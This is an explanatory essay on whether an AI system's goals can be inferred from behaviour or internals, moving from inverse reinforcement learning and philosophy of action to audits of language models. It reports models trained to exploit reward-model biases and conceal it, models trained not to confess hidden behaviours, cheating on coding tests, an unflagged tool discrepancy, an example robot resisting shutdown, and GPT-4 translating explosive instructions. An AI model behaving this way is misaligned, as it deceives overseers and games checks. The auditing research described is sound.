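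The policy does not determine how much of an action's appeal lies in its immediate reward and how much in where it leads, which is the difference between a terminal and an instrumental goal. An agent that collects keys and opens chests may want the chests or, like Langosco and colleagues' agent, behave as if it wanted the keys. We can separate immediate rewards from later prospects by observing the agent in a second environment, where its actions have the same immediate rewards but lead somewhere else. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount rates, determines the reward function up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Cevher and colleagues, 2022) turned "sufficiently different" into a necessary and sufficient condition on the rank of a matrix,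 which is easy to check. It also gave conditions under which the data are good enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even though the reward function remains ambiguous.

So even if an agent's behaviour in a single environment fits several goals, it may still be possible to find its goal. But these results assume that the agent's rewards stay the same across environments, that the agent knows how each environment works, and that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions.

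### Differences that stay hidden

In practice an investigator may have only one environment to observe. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what would stay hidden there even with unlimited data, by finding every change to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged.

One such change assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. The agent gains extra reward when it enters a state and loses it when it leaves. Over a whole journey these amounts cancel, except for one that depends only on where the agent started, so they never affect what it should do. This is true in any environment with the same discount rate, so the difference is harmless.

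Other hidden differences can affect what an agent does in a new environment. Suppose pressing a button lights a red lamp or a green lamp, each half the time. One agent gets a reward of 1 from either colour, while another gets 12 from green and −10 from red. Pressing is worth 1 on average to both, so they press equally often. If someone rewires the button to always light the red lamp, the first agent still has reason to press it, but the second has reason to stop. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results. Whatever average values we choose for the affected actions, some reward function gives them those values in the new environment and still fits all the original behaviour. The proof requires that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself.

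The coin agent's training hid another such difference, because no move could take the agent to a coin in the middle of a level.

A perfect maximiser's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. If an agent makes more mistakes when its options are close in value, and we know how noisy its choices are, we can also use the frequency of its mistakes to estimate how close the options are.

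| Difference between two reward functions | Can a perfect maximiser's behaviour reveal it? | Can a noisy chooser's behaviour reveal it? | Can it matter in a new environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits that cancel over a journey | No | No | Not if the discount rate stays the same |
| How much worse the rejected actions are | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards for different results of one action, with the same average | No | No | Yes |
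| Rewards in states the agent cannot reach | No | No | Yes |

How much this matters depends on what we want the reward function for. Any reward function with the same optimal policies is enough to copy a perfect maximiser in the environment where we found it. But someone who asks about a model's goals usually wants to know what it will do in other environments, and the last three rows are a problem for that purpose.

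### An agent that always presses A

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that we know how the agent turns rewards into actions. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes everything about how well or badly the agent pursues its rewards, including its biases and its limited foresight. Together they give the policy:

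p(R) = π.

Even if we know the agent's policy π completely, we have one equation, p(R) = π, with two unknowns, the planner p and the reward function R. Any reward function is compatible with the policy, because for any R we can let p be the planner that ignores R and returns π.

Suppose an agent with two buttons, A and B, always presses A. It may be rational and value A, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. It may be anti-rational and dislike A, with a reward of −1 for A and 0 for B and a planner that picks the action with the lowest reward. Or it may be indifferent, with a reward of 0 for both and a planner hard-wired to press A regardless of the rewards.

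Watching the model press A again doesn't help distinguish between the three accounts. Each gives every press a probability of 1, so by Bayes' rule the odds between them are the same after a million presses as before the first.

Observing the agent in new situations doesn't help identify its goal either, although it did help Amin and Singh. Suppose we charge the agent for pressing A, and it pays any price below five coins and otherwise presses B. If it is rational, A is worth five coins to it. If it is anti-rational, it hates A, enjoys losing coins and always does what it likes least. If it is hard-wired, its rule is "press A when the price is below five". We can extend each account in this way to cover anything the agent does, because a policy already includes what it would do in every situation.

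Someone who wanted to help the agent would have to choose between these accounts, even though they all predict the same presses. Removing button A would harm the rational agent, benefit the anti-rational one and make no difference to the indifferent one. The accounts also differ on what would happen if someone repaired the agent's planning and left its rewards alone, since the anti-rational agent would then switch to B. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function compatible with everything observed on which the policy's loss is at least half the maximum possible.

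Even an agent's full program may not show what its goal is. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press another button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. The algorithm is a complete explanation of the agent's process, but it fits three explanations of the agent's goal: it likes the first button and the switch coerces it into pressing the second, it likes the second button and the switch frees it to press that one, or it always does what it wants and the switch changes what it wants.

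One commenter on the post replied that the example leaves out biology. If the switch makes a person do things that reduce their evolutionary fitness, it has probably damaged them, and what they did before is a better guide to what they want. This assumes that people's goals are the same as evolution's, which Armstrong and Mindermann deny. Another commenter suggested requiring a planner to be much better than chance at getting its reward. This rules out the anti-rational and indifferent accounts, but the commenter added that it tends to favour instrumental subgoals over the agent's ultimate goals. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same weakness.

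### How much rationality to assume

The simplest way to rule out these unwelcome accounts is to assume that the agent is rational. If the agent that always presses A maximises its reward, and is not indifferent, then it values A. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume something like this, and the assumption may be close to true for a program built to maximise something.

Assuming that choices are rational is less safe for people, who make systematic mistakes. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate did not want to miss it. A common compromise is to assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. This allows for occasional mistakes but not for habitual ones. If someone means to go to bed early but stays up late every night, an observer who treats mistakes as random will soon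 conclude that they prefer to stay up.

Researchers can also model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer these together with the preferences. But they have to assume that their list of biases is about right. Each of these assumptions narrows the set of possible goals, and none comes from the behaviour alone.

### Why the simplest explanation may not be the right one

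Scientists always have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a policy called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this policy doesn't favour the hypothesis that "the agent likes A and goes for what it likes". They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Any planner and reward function that together produce the policy give us a program for it, because we only have to run the planner on the reward function. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But the odd pairs are hardly any longer than that program. Once we have the policy, it takes only about a line to add "ignore the reward and do this", or "reward whatever this policy does, then pick the action with the highest reward". These pairs are therefore about as simple as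 a pair can be, at least in any ordinary programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the planner and reward function we would accept as a reasonable account of a human being take longer to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of these people's policies includes what they would pay, but a reasonable planner and reward function must also determine how far each price was from what the person really thought the goods were worth.

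This last step is a conjecture, and it seems the weakest part of the argument. An account can give more information than the policy does without needing a longer program. If human behaviour comes from a set of wants and a fallible planner, the shortest way to reproduce it may be to write down both. A similar argument could be made in physics, where we could treat the entire history of the universe as one enormous law with no initial conditions, but few physicists would conclude from it that simplicity is no help in finding the real laws.

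The objection about signs is harder to answer. If a planner and a reward function produce a policy, then the reversed planner and the reversed reward function produce the same policy, and the two descriptions have nearly the same length. "Pick the highest reward; A is worth 1" and "pick the lowest reward; A is worth −1" differ by a few characters, and which one is shorter may depend on the programming language, so description length is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent likes or dislikes what it does.

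Banning the three odd accounts would not help, because others would take their place. On one of these, the agent is hard-wired in half of all situations and, in the other half, values doing exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

### How people manage

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people routinely work out one another's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as nearly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Davidson's and Lewis's principle of charity is an attempt to state some of them.

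This explains how people succeed without refuting the theorem, but it assumes that the observer and the observed are alike in the relevant ways. Even people don't fully agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of assumptions and enough data will be sufficient to infer the rest. How well human assumptions would work for a machine depends partly on whether the orthogonality thesis is true, meaning that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

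Someone who thinks goals are patterns can accept nearly all of this. On that view, the principle of charity is part of what it means to have a goal, so an "anti-rational agent that hates A" is only a perverse description of an agent that likes A. The disagreement is about whether there is any fact beyond the pattern that this description could get wrong. The theorem doesn't settle that, but it does show that anyone who infers a goal from behaviour has assumed something about the agent's rationality, whether or not they have stated it.

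### Trading beliefs against desires

Philosophers reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. According to the economist Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, someone who chooses one thing when another was available shows that they prefer it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that this ignores the chooser's beliefs. Romeo drinks poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. She is alive, so he could have lived with her, but his choice does not show that he preferred death to a life with her. To infer a preference from a choice, we have to know what options the chooser believed they had.

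If we don't know this, we can explain the same action with different pairs of beliefs and desires, as with the man who takes an umbrella. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens could beat her. Bob is unlikely to have that hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare cards. Two explanations fit her call, with opposite desires and opposite beliefs. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to attract Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he has the four tens.

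One natural reply is that we could show Alice Bob's cards before she decides. If she sees that his hand is weaker than hers and still calls, she presumably wants the money. Experimenters can try something similar with language models by changing what a model believes about its situation and watching whether its behaviour changes. The method assumes that the subject has formed the belief the experimenter intended and acts sensibly to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the method would work for a human Alice, but point out that using it already requires many assumptions about her.

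### Rabbits and quus

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing won't help, because pointing at a rabbit is also pointing at a part and a stage of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same", and could always choose a translation that made the answer fit any of these meanings. As with Alice's beliefs and desires, a change in one part of the interpretation makes up for a change in another.

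Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers were disposed to say and still be incompatible with each other. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that this is only the ordinary difficulty of choosing between theories on limited evidence. Quine answered that the problem goes further, because even all the physical facts would not determine which manual was right. If Quine is correct, a complete process explanation would not determine what a system's words or internal states were about.

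Many of Quine's alternatives are harmless when applied to goals, though. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants undetached parts of cheese go to the same places, and we would feed them the same things. Quine agreed that a sensible linguist would choose "rabbit", but he regarded that choice as the linguist's practical preference. The alternatives for the agent that always presses A are more serious, because whether it is getting what it wants depends on which of them is true.

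Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a similar problem about following a rule. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Your past answers fit both rules, just as the coin agent's moves in training fitted two goals, so the sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant plus.

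Kripke gives two reasons why your dispositions can't settle which function you meant, even if you were disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. First, your dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime, whereas addition covers all numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry a digit, we can say that they mean addition and do it badly, or that they mean some stranger function and compute it perfectly. To call their answers mistakes, we must already have decided what they meant. The same problem arises in separating a planner from a reward function.

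Saying that simple rules are more probable doesn't help either. Kripke replies that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but can't tell us what the fact is. Some philosophers answer that what you mean depends on how you would respond under ideal conditions, with unlimited time and no lapses of attention. They then have to specify these conditions without assuming which rule you were following.

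Kripke also applies the argument to machines. Whether a calculator has malfunctioned or correctly computed an unusual function depends on what its designer intended. Appealing to the designer's intention is less helpful for a trained neural network because, as with the coin agent, training may not produce the goal the developers intended.

Armstrong and Mindermann are more hopeful about inspecting an agent's internal workings. They write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Both call in the hand described, but anyone who reads the programs will say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob. This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. A human brain or a neural network has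 no labels, so an investigator has to find out what each part represents before reading a goal from it.

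## The view that a goal is an internal cause

Armstrong and Mindermann's two programs for Alice both call Bob's bet and differ only in the calculation behind the call. On the view that goals are internal causes, that calculation makes it true that one Alice wants the money and the other wants Bob. Block's machine has no goals on this view, however well it performs, because it represents no outcome. A process explanation can establish a goal if it covers the part of the process that caused the action.

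### Having a reason and acting on it

Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) gives the classic argument that reasons are causes. Suppose a man gives money to a charity. He wants to help the people it serves, and he also wants to impress his employer, who chairs it. Either want would make sense of the gift, but he may have given only to impress his employer. Davidson's view was that, in that case, only the want to impress his employer caused the gift. Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an action by making it intelligible, and that this has nothing to do with causes. But both wants make the gift intelligible, so intelligibility can't explain why only one of them was his reason for giving.

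Davidson's opponents objected that causes fall under laws, and that no law lets us predict what people with given wants will do. Davidson replied that we can know that a brick broke a window without knowing any law about bricks and windows. Some law may cover a person's action, but it may be a law of physics or neurology that doesn't refer to wants. In a neural network, the causes are patterns of numbers, so someone who has found the pattern that caused an action still has to show that the pattern is a want.

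In a later essay, "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson showed that a want and a belief can cause a movement without being the person's reason for making it. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused his grip to loosen, and he got what he wanted, but he did not loosen it for that purpose. Davidson concluded that a reason has to cause an action in the right way, and he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

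A common suggestion is that the desire must guide the movement as well as start it. A climber who meant to drop the other man would try something else if the rope jammed, while the nervous climber would not. Intention then depends partly on what the agent would have done if things had gone differently, a condition researchers can state formally.

### Intention in a causal model

Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action, had it guaranteed the same outcome, would have been just as good for the agent.

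In one of their examples, a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. Suppose the garage is worth 40 to him and the payout is 100, so the fire leaves him 60 better off than doing nothing. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would gain more by doing nothing (100 rather than 60), so he intended to get the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would still gain him 0 and the fire would still be the better choice. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would burn.

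In symbols, let π be the policy the agent followed, π̂ another policy it could have followed, U its utility and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if, for some π̂,

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set satisfies the same condition. E stands for the expected value. The requirement that the set be as small as possible is needed because guaranteeing the payout and the destruction of the car together would also make the fire unnecessary, and the car would otherwise count as intended. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intended each outcome.)

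Using sets allows for actions done for several reasons at once. Suppose a donation costs the giver 1 and brings three benefits worth 4 each, for a total of 11. The giver would still donate if one or two of the benefits were guaranteed anyway, since not donating would then be worth only 4 or 8, but would stop if all three were guaranteed, since not donating would be worth 12. The giver therefore intended all three benefits, but not the newsletter that the charity will also send. An agent can intend means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished, because it could skip either step if someone guaranteed the result.

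To apply the definition, we have to know which options the agent had, what it believed each would lead to, and how much it valued the results. Ward and colleagues show why belief matters with the example of a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He did not intend this, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Davidson's climber is a harder case, since he knows what loosening his grip will do. The definition excludes him only if we have already established that he didn't decide to loosen his grip. The definition also gives the same answer for any two agents with the same options, beliefs, values and policy, so we can't use it to determine which of two sufficient reasons actually led the man to give to charity.

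Because an AI system's beliefs are hard to examine, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which an investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get the user to seek help.

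The test worked less well in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized that the instructions were for C-4 until the user named it, in which case it did not intend to teach the user to make explosives. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, in which case it may have intended to teach them. The two replies don't show what GPT-4 took the text to be about, which we would need to know to choose between these explanations.

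### What a circuit diagram leaves out

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a programme for finding goals of this kind by inspecting the system. Propositional interpretability means recovering a system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards a proposition like "it is hot outside". Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

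Most interpretability research looks for features and circuits instead. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a circuit as a graph of the components behind a behaviour and how they causally interact. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats a study of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, as the best available standard for such work. In that study, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

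Suppose we had a complete diagram of this kind, showing every component of a model and its effect on every other. We could use it to predict everything the model does, but we would still have to work out the model's goals. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Even when we know which proposition a system represents, we need to know its attitude to that proposition. A system that represents a bank as often refusing loans to a certain group may believe that this happens, or it may have it as a goal. The diagram would contain the facts that determine which is true, but to use them we need a theory of what makes an internal state a desire, and a desire for one thing rather than another.

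Philosophers have no complete theory of this kind, but most of their proposals rely on information, use or both. In information-based proposals, a state represents whatever it normally carries information about, so a neuron that fires when an edge is in view represents edges. In use-based proposals, what a state represents depends on its effects. For example, a system desires an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

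Information is less helpful for finding goals, since a goal is usually about something that hasn't happened yet. This affects probes, which are classifiers that researchers train to read a fact from a network's activity. Researchers have trained probes to read the position of the pieces from a network that plays the board game Othello. When they changed the network's pattern for a black piece into its pattern for a white one, its moves changed to fit the new position. They could train these probes because they knew where the pieces were. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need systems whose goals they already knew. Chalmers concedes that probes and the other current methods of reading a network's internals don't obviously extend from beliefs to goals.

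Appealing to how the system uses an internal state works better, but it brings this position closer to the first one. Suppose we look inside the agent that always presses A and find that it computes a number for each button and presses the one with the higher number. Then it is not hard-wired to press A. Someone could still say that the numbers measure how much it hates each button and that it always does what it hates most. Chalmers would answer that desiring something partly consists in acting to bring it about. This seems right, but it is also one of the assumptions that Davidson and Lewis needed in order to interpret behaviour.

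Chalmers argues that beliefs and desires are worth using even if the diagram predicts everything. He accepts that an account of the algorithm will often predict better, but says it would be very hard for people to follow, would miss generalisations, and would not explain why the system acted as it did.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The most direct way to test whether inspection can reveal a goal is to give a model one and ask someone else to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) did this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model acquired its objective. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the programs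 that score a language model's answers during training). One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues found that the model also did things it believed reward models liked but that training had never reinforced. This is a good reason to credit it with a goal, because the single aim of pleasing reward models would extend to new cases, while a collection of separate habits would not.

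Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. The three with access to its internals and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. This shows that outsiders can find a hidden objective, but not that they can find it by looking inside the model, because the three teams could also search the training data for the documents that had taught the model the objective.

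Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained it not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

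The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings of documents, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. This did not involve looking inside the model. It worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with a success rate above 80%. The tools that read or altered the models' internals helped a little on some of the easier targets, but they made the investigator slightly worse on average on the models with the strongest training against confession.

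One reason was that the investigator often had the evidence but could not interpret it. For a model that cheated at programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the features included one for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Chalmers says a list of features leaves out this step of interpretation.

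The success rates also measure something easier than finding a goal. Most of the 14 behaviours are habits, such as flattering the user or growing more excitable as a conversation goes on. Naming one of these describes part of the model's policy. Only a few, such as secretly trying to make the user emotionally attached, involve an outcome that the model could be said to pursue.

Prompting worked better than inspection, but this doesn't refute the view that goals are internal causes. Doctors diagnose many infections from symptoms, even though an infection is inside the body. The result does mean that people who hold the view can't yet claim it leads to the best method.

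### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, developed a tool whose output is closer to sentences. The tool, called a natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the model. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in a short English text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original activation.

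They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (mean squared error of the reconstructions) / (mean squared error from always guessing the average activation).

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The two copies first learned from another Claude model's summaries of texts, and this training typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. Training on the summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from their style keep the descriptions readable.

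The descriptions can still reveal a lot. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model then rhymed with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, although some of the new lines made little sense. The word in the description therefore corresponded to something that helped cause the rhyme.

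Another case concerned whether a model meant to deceive. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the point where the model stated its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features affect an output, confirmed that the model had computed 491 in advance and relied on it more than on the tool's result. That method did not test whether the model had planned to deceive, so the conclusion about deception rests on the descriptions alone.

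This matters because the descriptions often contain false claims. One description of the couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. Another, of a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs at several nearby tokens is more likely to be true. These rules of thumb come from claims that researchers can check against the text, but nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning in the same way.

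Later work has reduced the errors. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, note that two descriptions can lead to the same best guess at an activation but leave different ranges of activations possible. They rewarded the verbalizer for narrowing this range, which slowed the growth of false claims during training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

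The improved descriptions were no better at showing why the model had given an answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct option, then one question with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, which would indicate that the mark had misled it. The improved descriptions were no better than the original ones at distinguishing the cases where the mark had misled the model from those where it had not. They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done otherwise, which is the information that Ward and colleagues' definition requires.

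Šekrst and Geld think the score itself is the problem. A description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as "the man in the red hat" can pick out the right person in a crowd without saying what he is doing there. Reconstruction tests only whether the description picks out the activation. To test what the description says about the activation's role, researchers have to intervene, as they did with the rabbit.

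Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the autoencoder to an AI agent that was auditing a version of the model from Marks and colleagues' study. The agent succeeded if it found the root cause, which was that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and no training data, and less than 3% of the time without the autoencoder, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

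This is better evidence for inspection than the original game, because the agent could not look up the documents. But the success rate is low, and the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never connected them to reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

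### Several circuits for one behaviour

If a goal is an internal cause, an investigator needs to be able to identify that cause. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on whether investigators can do this. They trained networks small enough to let them list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as "exactly one of A and B is true". A network could compute this function by checking that at least one is true and that they are not both true, or by checking for A without B and for B without A. Both methods give the same answer for every input.

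Inspecting a network may not show which method it uses. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of a single network, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also correctly predicted what would happen when they changed the network's internal states, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network. The underdetermination that Armstrong and Mindermann found in behaviour therefore also occurs inside the system.

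Having several explanations that fit may be less of a problem for inferring goals. Two circuits that compute the same thing by different steps can have the same goal, just as two chess programs can both aim at checkmate while searching the board in different orders. The problem is serious only when the rival explanations differ on which outcome the system represents, as the two programs for Alice do. Studies of small networks may also overstate the problem, because these networks do so little that many explanations fit. Dennett's point about codebreaking would apply here too, since an explanation of a network that does more has to account for more. But nobody can list all the explanations of a large network, so this is unconfirmed. Méloux and colleagues also mention a framework based on several complementary tests, so that an explanation that passes one by luck may fail another.

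### Planted goals and natural ones

Audits like these can be scored only because the experimenters planted what the auditors were looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the task too easy. Training a model on a narrow set of examples changes a small part of it that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a goal that emerged over all of its training might be spread more widely.

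In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the same kinds of tool on behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigators renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30, so the original names had evidently misled it. Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, than with the transcript alone. The autoencoders' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but it included an explicit statement that one had caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that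 did affect the behaviour.

Inspection tools could fail this test and still identify a longer-lasting goal, because the test was about predicting the effects of particular words. Karvonen and colleagues also let the agent read activations but not alter them, which ruled out the method that worked best for Dallas and the rabbit. Inspection has also had successes with natural behaviour. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it switched. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training data into English but not the answers, and they then found such data. However, they had found a mistaken assumption about the user and its source in training, rather than a goal.

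### Representing a goal without pursuing it

A system can also represent an outcome without aiming at it. A model that writes a story about a burglary presumably represents what the burglar wants, and a model that advises on a negotiation represents what both sides want. In the coin agent, the critic assigned a high value to the end wall, but the actor moved the agent through the wall and beyond it. An investigator who finds a goal represented in a network still has to show that it causes the network's actions.

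The usual answer is to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a line of code in its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then took the autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the difference to adjust the activation. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random adjustment. They regard this as evidence that they had changed what the model believed about its situation. But the setup is fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

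As the climber shows, a state can cause behaviour without being the reason for it. Chalmers describes a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge. The feature caused this, but it doesn't follow that the model was trying to achieve anything. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar doubt about the odd and even numbers. The state that the researchers changed might be a belief, a record of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs, and the same adjustment would affect all of these in the same direction. The adjustment's wider effects might help to distinguish them. If the model had come to believe that even numbers carried a penalty, its answer to a question about how the scoring works should also mention the penalty, whereas a mere push towards odd numbers would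 leave that answer unchanged.

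## The view that language models have no goal to find

On the fourth position, a language model may have nothing more than a push towards certain words, a possibility Šekrst and Geld could not rule out. If so, an investigator who asks what the model was trying to achieve is often asking about something that does not exist. In its strongest form, the position is that language models have no intentions of any kind. In a weaker form, it is that a model pursues whatever its prompt asks for but has no goals of its own that last from one prompt to the next. The weaker form is more plausible, and it is still a problem for anyone searching for hidden goals, since those are supposed to last.

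### What went wrong with the talking apes

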